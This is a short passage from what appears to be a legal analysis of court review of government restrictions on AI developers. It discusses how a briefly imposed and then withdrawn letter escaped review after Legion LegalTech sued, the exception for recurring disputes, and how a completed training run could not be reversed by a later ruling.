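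A brief measure can avoid court review altogether, as the June letter did. Legion LegalTech sued on the letter's eleventh day, and the government withdrew it a week later. A president could try to repeat this with a series of short restrictions, ending each one before a judge ruled. The exception for recurring disputes exists partly to prevent that, but it would help only a company willing to continue its suit after regaining what it had lost.

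The effects of an early ruling for the developer could be just as hard to reverse. If a judge let a large training run proceed and the developer finished it while the government appealed, a later ruling could block further runs but could not undo the completed one.
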